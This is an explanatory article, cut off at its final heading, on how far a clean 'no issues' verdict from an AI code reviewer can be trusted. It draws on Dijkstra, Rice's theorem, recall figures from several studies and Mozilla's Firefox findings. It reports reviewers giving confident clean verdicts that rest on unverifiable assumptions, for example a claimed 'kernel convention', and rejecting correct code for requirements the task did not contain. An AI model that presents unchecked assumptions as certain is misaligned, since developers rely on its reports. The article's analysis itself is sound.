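# Claims of no bugs or no vulnerabilities in AI code review and security audits

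## What does a reviewer claim when it says code has no bugs?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a program, or a proposed change to one, and looks for mistakes before the code goes into use. A security audit examines the code more thoroughly, and often the running system too, for ways an attacker could abuse it. An AI reviewer is a language model, or an agent built on one, that reads code and reports bugs or vulnerabilities. AI reviewers now do much of the work in both code review and security audits. They often give a clean verdict, which means they report nothing wrong, either by saying so ("no issues found") or by not reporting any flaws.

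What the verdict means depends on what counts as a flaw. Take a small Java function that returns the midpoint of two whole numbers, the sort of thing a search routine uses to halve the range it still has to look through:

```java
long midpoint(long a, long b) {
    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

Nobody can tell whether code works without a specification, which states what the code must and must not do. A bug is a departure from that specification. Suppose a function is specified to return the number halfway between a and b, rounded down, for any a and b with 0 ≤ a ≤ b. For 2 and 5 it returns 3, which is correct. If the specification asked for rounding up, the same 3 would be a bug.

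The function does have a bug. A Java "long" has 64 bits, and the largest value it can hold is 2^63 − 1. If a and b are both 2^62, their sum is 2^63, which is one too large. Java wraps the sum to −2^63 without warning, and the function returns −2^62 instead of 2^62. The bug affects about half of all permitted pairs, but none of the pairs of small numbers that a programmer would type in as a test.

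A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner forbids. The midpoint bug is a vulnerability only in some programs. For example, if a server takes a and b from any visitor, uses the result as a position in a file, and crashes when the position is negative, a stranger can shut it down by sending two numbers. A claim about security therefore depends on who controls the inputs and what the owner forbids, and owners seldom write all of this down.

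### One input against all inputs

Write P for the program, X for the set of inputs that the specification covers, and S(x, y) for "y is an acceptable result on input x". Then:

- P has a bug: there is some x in X for which S(x, P(x)) is false.
- P is correct: for every x in X, S(x, P(x)) is true.

Each statement is the negation of the other, but they need very different evidence. One pair of numbers is enough to prove that the midpoint function has a bug, since anybody can run it on that pair and check the result. Even a million successful runs don't prove that a function is correct. For a whole application, x also covers much more than a pair of numbers, including every sequence of requests, every file, every setting and every accident of timing.

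A claim that code has a bug is easier to check than a claim that it has none, because a single bad input proves the bug, even though finding that input can be as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025), a textbook on tools that examine programs without running them, gives a two-line program that reads three integers and prints whether their cubes add up to 42. Whether it could ever print "true" was an open question from 1954 until 2019. Finding three integers that work took over a million hours of computing, but any computer can check them instantly. Another example in the book is a short loop that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. By 2020 people had checked every starting value up to 2^68 and the loop had always stopped, but nobody has proved that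 it stops for every starting value.

The best-known remark on the subject is the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's statement, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He reached it through an argument about hardware. A circuit on a machine at his university multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases.

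Computers have become faster since. At a billion tests a second Dijkstra's multiplier would take about seven months. But the numbers have grown too. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, roughly 3.4 × 10^38, and at the same billion a second they would take about 10^22 years. (The condition 0 ≤ a ≤ b on the midpoint function divides that by eight.)

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. As the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a function with finitely many inputs can be tested on all of them, and even with infinitely many, tests do show the absence of bugs on the inputs tried. At the rate above, testing a function of a single 32-bit integer on every input takes about four seconds. Some of Dijkstra's contemporaries expected more from testing. *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the report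 on a NATO conference held near Rome in October 1969, records Alan Perlis arguing that a number of well-chosen test cases would be sufficient, and that the difficulty was choosing them. Dijkstra answered with a shorter version of his remark. Peter Lucas, of IBM's Vienna laboratory, then described a compiler error that the compiler's writers and the product test had both missed, but that an attempted proof had exposed. When asked how often such obscure errors occur in practice, he said that nobody knew.

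People who quote Dijkstra also tend to drop his condition that a convincing demonstration of correctness is impossible as long as one treats the mechanism as a black box. He concluded that one has to look inside. The midpoint function can be checked this way if its body is replaced with a + (b − a) / 2. Because 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the difference b − a lies between 0 and 2^63 − 1, so it does not overflow. Adding half of it to a gives a number between a and b, so the sum does not overflow either. Ordinary arithmetic therefore applies, and the result is the midpoint rounded down. This argument covers some 2^125 inputs without running the function on any of them. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, Dijkstra went further and called a convincing proof the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly.

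An AI reviewer also examines the code itself, so Dijkstra's remark about testing does not by itself discredit its clean verdict. The strength of that verdict depends on whether the reviewer worked through an argument that covers every input or looked for code that resembles familiar mistakes and found none, and it can report "no issues found" in either case.

### What Rice's theorem excludes

No program can read every other program and always decide correctly whether it meets its specification. This follows from a more general result that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. Put in terms of programs, the result is that if a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no general method can decide for every program whether it has that property.

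The midpoint function shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program meets the midpoint specification. Take any program Q and any input i, and build a program T that first runs Q on i, discards the result, and then returns a + (b − a) / 2. If Q eventually stops on i, T returns correct midpoints. If Q runs forever, T never returns and so breaks the specification. The checker's answer about T would therefore reveal whether Q stops on i. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already shown no program can solve for every Q and i, so the checker cannot exist.

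Møller and Schwartzbach prove that no tool can decide in every case whether a program may fail when it runs, even if the tool is given only programs that are sure to stop.

An AI reviewer is itself a program, so the theorem applies to it. If it answers "correct" or "incorrect" for every program anyone submits, some of its answers are wrong, and better training will not change that. But the theorem does not establish how many are wrong, or whether they concern programs that anybody would write. Rice also noted that special methods will exist for particular functions, and the short argument about a + (b − a) / 2 is one. A tool may also decline to answer. The analysers that Møller and Schwartzbach describe answer "yes" only when the property definitely holds and "maybe" otherwise. The theorem allows this, but it also allows a tool that always answers "maybe". Finally, the theorem concerns idealised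 machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could try them all, but this would be impractically slow, as in the earlier example of 10^22 years.

### Four readings of a clean verdict

So a clean verdict could mean several things, and people use the same few words for all of them. From weakest to strongest:

1. The reviewer reported nothing.
2. The reviewer searched a stated part of the code for stated kinds of flaw, with stated effort, and found nothing.
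3. The code has no flaw of a named class, provided that stated assumptions hold.
4. The code has no flaw.

The claim that a reviewer reported nothing is very weak, because it can be true when no review took place. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes an AI reviewer that runs on pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers submit on the code-hosting site GitHub. Several agents examine a change in parallel, each for a different class of problem, and a further step tests their candidate findings against the code's behaviour to remove false ones. If no findings remain, the status entry on the pull request shows that no issues were detected. If the run crashes or exceeds its time limit, it also posts no findings. GitHub marks the outcome "neutral" in both cases, and the entry's title shows which one occurred. The system does not always post a comment confirming a clean review,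 so a programmer who looks only for comments may see none in either case.

"Found nothing within this scope" is more informative, but only to someone who knows the scope. By default, Anthropic's reviewer looks for bugs that would break software in production and leaves out missing tests. A customer can add a file of instructions that makes it skip whole folders or categories of finding, or post at most five minor comments. OpenAI's reviewer has a narrower scope in one respect. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, it flags only issues that it grades P0 or P1, its labels for high-priority risks, so code with no flagged issues could still have any number of lesser bugs. Anthropic does not present a review with no findings as approval. Its product announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, says that approving a change is still a human decision. It also reports that in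 Anthropic's own use, 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines drew findings, against 31% of changes under 50 lines, so about one in six of the large changes and more than two thirds of the small ones came back clean.

A claim that code has no flaws of a named class, such as reads past the end of an array, covers every input, so it needs an argument that covers every input. A machine-checked formal proof can supply one. So can a "sound" analyser, which never misses an error of the kinds it was built to detect, though it may raise warnings about code that is fine. (The word has a different meaning for automated testing tools. As Møller and Schwartzbach note, people call such a tool sound when every error it reports is genuine, even though it may miss many others.) The claim depends on the argument's assumptions as much as on the class it names. Many analysers for real languages give up soundness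 in places to gain speed or precision, for example in how they treat reflection, a Java feature that lets a program choose at run time which code to call. The guarantee is also limited to the named class, so a program proved free of array-bounds errors may still round a midpoint the wrong way.

The claim "the code has no flaw" requires all of this for every class of flaw at once, with no assumption that could fail and a specification that covers everything anyone would later object to. It is also harder to support for larger programs. Dijkstra observed that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like p^N. For a thousand functions, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37% if their errors are independent.

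"Reported nothing" and "found nothing" describe a review, while the two stronger claims describe the code. Reviews that find nothing, however many there are, don't establish either stronger claim without further argument. Møller and Schwartzbach give an example of a short C program full of memory errors that occur only when its argument count is exactly 42. With its usual warnings switched on, gcc detects no errors in it. The claim "there is nothing to find" is therefore false of this program, even though gcc found nothing.

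### Misses, false alarms, recall and precision

A reviewer can go wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is a real flaw that it did not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported flaw that is not real. Take 200 changes, with made-up numbers and at most one flaw in each:

| | Change has a flaw | Change has no flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports a flaw | 24 | 6 (false alarms) | 30 |
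| Reviewer reports nothing | 16 (misses) | 154 | 170 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the review finds, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 24 of 30, or 80%. The share of clean verdicts that are wrong is a separate measure, here 16 of 170, or about 9%.

Either measure is easy to raise if one ignores the other. A reviewer that flagged all 200 changes would have perfect recall but a precision of 20%, while one that correctly reported a single flaw and missed the other 39 would have perfect precision but a recall of 2.5%. For someone relying on a clean verdict, recall is the measure that matters, and it is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This figure reflects precision, and overstates it if engineers sometimes ignore a wrong comment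 without marking it. The announcement gives no figure for recall. A company can collect ratings on the comments its reviewer posts, but not on those it should have posted and didn't. Computing recall requires the total number of flaws actually present (the 40 at the foot of the table), which nobody knows for code in live use.

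## How often do AI reviewers pass flawed code?

Researchers estimate how many flaws an AI reviewer misses in two ways. They can give it code with known flaws and count how many it reports. This measures recall, the share of those flaws it finds, but often on code that looks little like the software people run. Or they can wait until a stronger reviewer checks the same real code, then count the flaws that the first reviewer missed. This gives only a minimum, because the stronger reviewer will have missed some too.

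### One flaw, reviewed 100 times

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes an experiment with a single known flaw. Security researcher Sean Heelan had found a vulnerability by hand in the login code of ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel, while auditing it. He gave the same code to o3, then a new OpenAI model, and reported the results in May 2025.

The flaw is a "use after free", meaning the program frees a block of memory and later keeps using it. Heelan judged it moderately difficult. Finding it requires following about 3,300 lines of code, but he thought he could walk a colleague through it in ten minutes. He gave o3 those lines, a short description of the server, and an instruction to look for use-after-free flaws. o3 could not run the code or open other files. He sent the same request 100 times.

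o3 found the flaw in 8 runs. In 66 runs it concluded that there was no bug, and Heelan counts the remaining 28 reports as false alarms. Those figures add up to 102, so either one of them is slightly off or a couple of runs fall under two headings, but it makes little difference. About two thirds of the reviews gave a clean verdict on code with a serious vulnerability in it, and over 90% missed the vulnerability. Two Anthropic models did no better: Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs of 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. With so few hits, the gap between 8 and 3 could be chance.

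Heelan next gave o3 the code for all of the server's commands, about 12,000 lines, instead of the code for just one. It found the flaw once in 100 runs. In the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar vulnerability in the code that logs a user off. The vulnerability was real, and he had overlooked it in his own work on the same code. Reading the report, he also realised that the repair he had proposed for the first flaw was not enough.

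The runs differed only in the randomness with which a language model picks its words, so a programmer who asked once would have got a warning or a clean verdict by luck. If each run independently has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, 28 runs give a 90% chance of finding it at least once, along with about eight false alarms to read through. At 1%, the same 90% chance takes about 230 runs. Heelan's prompt also told the model to prefer reporting no bugs over reporting false ones, though he says he has no idea whether this had any effect. His result covers one flaw in one program, tested with a model that newer ones have long overtaken, so the 8% can't be used to estimate the recall of current products.

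### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

In Heelan's experiment, the runs that raised a false alarm missed the real flaw, as did the runs that reported nothing. A benchmark that checks only whether a reviewer objects to vulnerable code would score the false alarms as successes. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how much difference this makes. Their benchmark, MALPR-Bench, published in August 2026, has 89 pull requests that each contain a known vulnerability and 50 harmless ones. For each vulnerable change, they specified in advance what a correct review must identify: the unsafe behaviour, the missing or broken condition, and the consequence.

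CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer with more than 300,000 installations on GitHub, was tested on 31 of the vulnerable changes, with any serious security finding counted as a decision to block. It blocked 24 and passed 7, a miss rate of 23%. But in 8 of the 24 it flagged a different issue. Counting those as misses too, it identified the real flaw in only 16 changes, and the miss rate rises to 48%.

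The higher figure is more worrying because a programmer can fix what the reviewer objected to and still leave the flaw in place. One of the changes let a user resume a saved run by giving its identifier, without checking that the run belonged to that user's project. CodeRabbit's only objection was to how the web page displayed secrets. If a programmer had corrected the display and resubmitted the change, the ownership check would still have been missing.

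CodeRabbit did worst on missing checks. It blocked 9 of 14 changes with this kind of flaw and named the flaw in 3. When the flaw was unsafe code that was present, it named 13 of 17. A missing check doesn't appear in the code, so a reviewer has to learn elsewhere that one is needed, for example from a similar function that has it. CodeRabbit named none of the 7 flaws whose evidence was in files the change did not touch, compared with 16 of the other 24.

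Chen and colleagues also built their own reviewer, PRGuard, and report that with the DeepSeek v4-pro model it named 22 of the 31 flaws, compared with CodeRabbit's 16. PRGuard's lead disappears if one splits the cases by origin. Nineteen come from project histories, where an earlier fix had left a related flaw unfixed. PRGuard itself had discovered the other 12 while running on a different model.

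| | 19 flaws from project histories | 12 flaws that PRGuard had discovered |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | blocked 14, named 12 | blocked 10, named 4 |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek v4-pro | blocked 12, named 12 | blocked 10, named 10 |

On the 19 cases that PRGuard did not help choose, each reviewer named the flaw in 12 and missed it in 7, a miss rate of 37%. This is probably the fairest comparison of the two, though 19 cases is a very small sample.

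The paper's largest test of recent models ran PRGuard on 63 vulnerable changes, excluding those PRGuard had discovered itself. It identified 54 of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 52 with DeepSeek v4-pro, missing 14% and 17%. Most of these cases were easy. Chen and colleagues created 37 of them by reversing part of a real security fix, so the change visibly removed a protection, and both models identified all 37. They missed 9 and 11 of the remaining 26, or 35% and 42%. GPT-5.5 also blocked only 26 of the 37 changes that removed a protection, so a team that looked only at the verdict would have merged the other 11, even though the reviews correctly explained the flaws.

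How often AI reviewers pass flawed code depends heavily on how much of the code they see. On 12 changes with missing protections, GPT-5.5 blocked one when shown only the changed lines, and for the wrong reason, while DeepSeek blocked none. With PRGuard's full procedure, which fetches related code from elsewhere in the repository, GPT-5.5 blocked six and DeepSeek five. A clean verdict from a reviewer that read only the changed lines was therefore almost no evidence that a change was free of such flaws. Chen and colleagues let OpenAI's Codex agent search entire repositories, but it still failed to identify three flaws that could be established only by comparison with similar code elsewhere. It blocked the change in four of six reviews but never named the flaw.

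These models also vary from run to run. When PRGuard reviewed 44 changes twice, its decision on whether to block the change differed between runs for up to a quarter of them, and whether it correctly named the flaw differed for about 7%. This looks much steadier than o3 did for Heelan, but 37 of the 44 were easy cases in which the change visibly removed a protection.

### Passing wrong code and rejecting correct code

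A reviewer can also avoid misses by objecting to nearly everything. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen measured both missed faults and false objections on the same tasks. They used over 700 short programming tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task has a written requirement, a correct solution and a faulty one. They asked five models whether a solution met its requirement. The models could not run any tests.

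They put the question in three forms. The simplest asked for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program wherever the answer was no. Here are some of the results for the shortest and longest forms:

| Model and task collection | Passed faulty code, short form | Passed faulty code, long form | Rejected correct code, short form | Rejected correct code, long form |
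|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 2.4% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 2.4% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 8.5% | 5.5% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, QuixBugs | 40.0% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QuixBugs | 27.5% | 30.0% | 52.5% | 77.5% |

(Jin and Chen call it a "false positive" when a model accepts faulty code. Here that is a miss, so anyone comparing their figures with those of other studies has to swap the labels.)

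How reliable an approval is depends on how often the model accepts correct programs as well as faulty ones. The collections hold equal numbers of each. In the short form, Mistral Small accepted 40% of the faulty QuixBugs programs and 60% of the correct ones, so four in ten of its approvals were wrong. Llama in the long form accepted 30% of the faulty programs and only 22.5% of the correct ones, so its approval was, if anything, a sign that the code was bad. GPT-4o in the long form accepted none of the 164 faulty HumanEval programs, so all its approvals on that collection were right, but it accepted only 44 of the 164 correct programs.

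In this study, asking models for reasons mostly made them more inclined to object rather than more accurate. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the models claimed in general terms that the logic was wrong, often without a testable counterexample. In another 14%, they faulted the code for breaking a requirement that the task did not contain. Heelan had tried to use the wording of a request to make a model object less readily. A vendor that tells its reviewer to post only high-priority findings is making the same kind of choice.

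The models tested were weaker than those in use now and read programs of a few lines, so the results don't measure how often current reviewers miss flaws.

### Real vulnerabilities dismissed as false alarms

AI reviewers that flag too many problems are tiresome to use, so developers add a step, like the one in Anthropic's reviewer, that discards doubtful findings before anyone sees them. This step adds another way to miss a vulnerability, because it can discard a correct finding.

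*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured how often AI agents pass flawed code when they sort through warnings from conventional scanners, which search source code for known dangerous patterns. The main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small Java web programs, 1,415 of which contain a planted vulnerability. Four scanners together flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs, or 98.3%. The best agent tested, the SWE-agent framework running on Claude Sonnet 4, cut that share to 6.3%.

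Xiong and Zhang then ran the same agent on the programs that really were vulnerable. It completed 1,411 of them and dismissed 314 as false alarms, or 22%. The average conceals an enormous spread:

| Type of vulnerability | Share of real cases dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Missing "secure" setting on a cookie | 50.0% |
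| Trust boundary violation | 77.1% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

In the three types with low figures, a browser, a database or the operating system treats text from an outsider as instructions. The agent can determine whether this happens by tracing the text through the program. A weak hash function works exactly as written, so detecting one requires knowing that its method is no longer strong enough for the purpose. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent either treated these warnings as advice on good practice or assumed protections that did not exist. A clean verdict from this system would be strong evidence that code is free of SQL injection flaws, but almost no evidence that it is free of weak hashing.

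They also tested 50 warnings that the scanner CodeQL had raised on real Java projects. GPT-5 in a framework called OpenHands recognised 93.3% of the false alarms. The reported percentages work out to 28 of 30 false alarms correctly dismissed, but also 12 of 18 real vulnerabilities wrongly dismissed. DeepSeek Chat in the same framework dismissed no real vulnerabilities but recognised only 38.7% of the false alarms. The numbers are small, but they show the same trade-off as Jin and Chen's study. Here, the model that dismissed more false alarms also dismissed more real vulnerabilities.

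A scanner had already shown all of these agents where to look. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested a reviewer that had to find the flaws itself. They gave GitHub Copilot's review feature labelled samples of vulnerable code from open-source projects in several languages. It often missed SQL injection, cross-site scripting and insecure deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data), and most of its comments were about minor matters such as style and typing errors. Xiong and Zhang's agent almost never dismissed the first two of these flaw types. The two studies used different systems and different code, so the contrast proves little by itself, but it is surely easier to confirm a flaw that somebody has pointed out than to notice it. The Copilot result is also for the product as it was in 2025.

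### What benchmark scores can hide

Every recall figure depends on a list of the flaws in the code, and such lists contain errors. In Heelan's experiment, for example, the 12,000 lines he gave to o3 contained a second vulnerability that nobody had listed. If he had not read the outputs closely, he would have counted reports of it as false alarms, and he would have had no reason to count it against the runs that missed it. Any benchmark built from real code may contain unlisted flaws too, which would make its recall figures too high.

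A list can also be too narrow, as in the OWASP Benchmark, where each program tests for one type of weakness. Xiong and Zhang looked at programs that their agents had called vulnerable but that the benchmark labels as free of weak encryption. All of them showed visitors internal error details when encryption failed, and the agents had flagged this. The warning was reasonable, but the benchmark scores it as a false alarm because it concerns another type of weakness.

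Experts also disagree over labels. In a further test on C and C++ code, two raters independently judged 50 warnings and disagreed on 7 before discussing them. One of the paper's two authors labeled 48 of the 50 Java warnings, consulting other experts when unsure.

A model may also have seen the answers in training. HumanEval, MBPP, QuixBugs and the OWASP Benchmark are all public, and the 37 easy cases in MALPR-Bench come from security advisories published in 2025, so a 2026 model could well have read the fixes. Memorised answers would make recall higher on these benchmarks than on new code. Xiong and Zhang checked for this by giving three models only the name of each OWASP file and asking whether the file was vulnerable. All three scored between 49.8% and 51.6%, no better than chance. This rules out answers memorised by file name, but a model could still recognise the code itself.

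The answers to their C and C++ test are less likely to have been in the model's training data, because the developers fixed the vulnerable versions 10 to 12 months after that data ended. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms in this test and wrongly dismissed only 1 of 28 real problems. But at least 12 of the false alarms were warnings that a variable was never used, which the agent could refute by searching the code for a use of it. The result is therefore weak evidence that the agent can judge subtle vulnerabilities in new code.

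Most of the test programs are also very small, whereas a flaw in a real application may involve several distant parts of the code. When Heelan increased the code under review from 3,300 lines to 12,000, o3's detection rate fell from 8 in 100 to 1 in 100. Xiong and Zhang repeated their C and C++ test with an agent that could not move between files, and its share of correct answers fell from 96% to 44%. In all 26 cases that it no longer answered correctly, the agent answered "unknown". That is much better than wrongly reporting no flaws, but a reviewer has to be allowed to give that answer, and its user has to see it.

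Benchmark recall overstates how many flaws AI reviewers catch in real work, because the test programs are small and some answers have leaked. The age of the tested models biases the figures in the opposite direction, since o3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are all much less capable than the models of late 2026. Hardly any recall figures exist for the newest models, and the best evidence comes from real software that they reviewed after earlier models had already done so.

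### Firefox after a stronger reviewer

Firefox is among the most carefully examined programs in the world. Mozilla, which makes it, has its own security team, pays outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities, and runs automated tests on it around the clock. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), a scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April 2026, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that it had identified. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called this "an extraordinary number". (A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the maker has had no time to prepare a fix.)

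Mozilla's technical account, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026), rates 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity bug. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of memory error that occurs and does not require proof that an attacker could exploit it. An attacker usually needs more than one such bug to take over the browser, because Firefox confines each site to a restricted process. To confirm that a suspected bug is real, Mozilla's system has the model write and run a test that triggers it, and discards any bug it cannot reproduce.

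If all 271 bugs were already in the code when Opus 4.6 scanned it, that first scan found 22 of at least 293 flaws, or less than 8%. This figure isn't a reliable measure of Opus 4.6's recall, because the comparison is far from controlled. Between the two counts, Mozilla built and kept improving its own harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and sends it through the code file by file. When Mozilla ran Opus 4.6 in that harness, it also found many previously unknown vulnerabilities. Neither account says that the two scans covered the same files with the same effort. The difference between 22 and 271 is therefore due to a better model, better tools and probably a longer search, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

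For someone relying on a clean report, the number of vulnerabilities that remain matters more than why the review missed them. Two months after a scan by one of the best models of February 2026, hundreds of vulnerabilities remained. Mozilla's examples include a 15-year-old bug in the code for a common part of web forms and a 20-year-old bug in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Another was in code that both Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively. Every earlier review of those parts of the code, by people or machines, had missed these bugs.

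Mythos Preview did not find everything that month either. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April releases. Of the 152 besides the 271, outsiders reported 41, and the other 111 came in roughly equal parts from Mythos Preview in other releases, other models, and older techniques such as fuzzing. Outsiders and older techniques therefore accounted for about 80 bugs. The model may have missed these or not yet reached those files, and Mozilla's breakdown doesn't show which.

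### Can the supply of findable bugs run out?

In Mozilla's April post, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one vulnerability, while defenders have to find them all with tools that leave gaps. Fuzzing reaches some parts of a browser better than others, and there are too few experts to read the rest. If a machine can cheaply find whatever an expert could, the code's owner can find it before attackers do. Holley concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will at last be able to find every one.

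Two observations support this. Mozilla had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can detect but Mythos Preview can't. It had also seen no bug from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Holley takes the second observation as a sign that stronger models will not keep uncovering stranger flaws indefinitely. He thinks Firefox's complexity is limited because people designed it in separate modules so that they could reason about it.

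Any program that fits on a disk has a finite number of defects, so knowing that the defects are finite doesn't help much. The two observations are more interesting, but both concern bugs that somebody has already found, so neither comparison includes bugs that both the experts and the model missed. A model that can find every category of bug can still miss many individual bugs. For example, o3 found the flaw in Heelan's login code in 8 runs and missed it in the other 92.

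Mozilla's engineers were more cautious in May. They wrote that they "haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs", and that scanning still focused on particular files and functions that people and automated signals had picked out. They had shipped further fixes from the same work in three other releases. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. These totals don't yet show that the bugs are running out, but they don't refute Holley either, because they rose as a result of a much stronger search. His view would have better support if repeated scans of unchanged code, each by a reviewer at least as strong as the last, found fewer and fewer bugs.

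Each release brings new code and new bugs, so Mozilla plans to scan every change as it arrives. Holley warns in a footnote that if AI systems write more of the code, it may grow beyond what people can understand, and its bugs may multiply at least as fast as the means of finding them. His argument depends on people still being able to reason about the software, a property he calls essential to maintain.

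Red Hat, a company that sells Linux systems to businesses, responded to Mozilla's April post by arguing for defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections so that one failure is not fatal. Firefox is already built this way, and Mozilla's May account shows why it works. Researchers had earlier found several ways out of Firefox's restricted processes that all relied on altering certain shared objects. Mozilla changed the design so that the objects could not be altered by default, rather than fixing each route separately. In the logs of the later AI scans, Mozilla saw the model try that approach many times and fail because of the change. Finding nothing there meant more than an ordinary clean verdict because Mozilla could see what the model had tried and why it had failed.

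## Why do AI reviewers sound surer than their record allows?

Mozilla could read what its model had tried against Firefox, but most people who receive a clean verdict see only the verdict. They can't tell from it whether the reviewer suspected a problem it couldn't confirm, or relied on another tool's report that a check was present without looking for it. The verdict also doesn't show how often such reviews miss problems.

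### Suspicions below the reporting threshold

OpenAI leaves some real flaws unreported on purpose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how they trained the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The team accepted "modestly reduced recall" in exchange for comments that developers would trust. They want the expected benefit of a comment to exceed its expected cost. If p is the probability that a finding is correct, the value of reporting it is

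p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

where S is what a caught flaw saves, V is the cost of having a person check the finding, and F is the damage done by a false alarm. This is positive when p is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose checking takes an hour and a false alarm costs two more in lost trust. If catching the flaw would save ten hours, the reviewer should report anything more than 25% likely to be real. If it would save only four, the bar rises to 50%, and the reviewer should keep quiet about a flaw that is slightly more likely than not to be imaginary.

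Here is an invented example. A reviewer examines ten changes, has one suspicion about each, and scores how likely it is to be real.

| Change | Score | Really flawed? | Bar at 80 | Bar at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | yes | reported | reported |
| B | 90 | yes | reported | reported |
| C | 85 | yes | reported | reported |
| D | 70 | no | silent | reported |
| E | 60 | yes | silent | reported |
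| F | 50 | no | silent | reported |
| G | 40 | yes | silent | reported |
| H | 30 | no | silent | silent |
| I | 20 | yes | silent | silent |
| J | 5 | no | silent | silent |

With the threshold at 80, the reviewer reports only three of the six flaws, with no false alarms. At 35, it reports five, along with two false alarms. The programmer never sees the scores, so at the higher threshold changes E and J look equally clean, even though the reviewer had rated E as probably flawed and J as almost certainly fine.

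Codex's reviewer learned its caution partly in training, so there may be no list of rejected findings for a customer to ask for. Customers can use written instructions to make it report only the most critical issues, as many findings as possible, or something in between. Unlike the shipped reviewer, the automated checks that OpenAI runs while training models to write code aim to catch as many mistakes as possible, and the team accepts false alarms from them. The shipped reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. OpenAI gives no figure for how many of the other 64% contained possible issues that the reviewer considered but didn't report.

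### Code the reviewer never saw

Sometimes a reviewer hasn't read the information that would have made it less confident. For example, a web page for deleting accounts might not require a login. This may be acceptable if the company's network blocks outsiders from reaching the page, but otherwise it is a serious vulnerability. The setting that controls access may be on another machine.

Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole repository and run code. This agrees with tests by Chen and colleagues, where models that saw only the changed lines overlooked almost every missing protection. But a repository rarely contains everything about how its owner runs the software.

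Missing context would do less harm if models stated their assumptions. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), two security experts read the explanations that four recent models gave for 64 vulnerable C functions and their repaired versions. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of responses relied on claims that nobody could verify from the supplied code, such as what an unseen function does. For one Linux kernel function, Claude Sonnet 5 answered "not vulnerable" on the grounds that the kernel always calls it with a valid argument. It described this as "an accepted kernel convention", but nothing in the supplied code supported the claim.

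A model that can't see enough of the code may also report bugs that aren't there. In a larger test with six models, Hu and colleagues included functions that acquire a resource, such as an open file, and never release it. The models flagged 75% of these, but also 73% of the safe versions, so their verdicts barely distinguished the two. The release often happens in code outside the extract, and the models tended to assume it didn't happen. They should have said that the answer depended on code they hadn't seen.

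### Assurances from other tools

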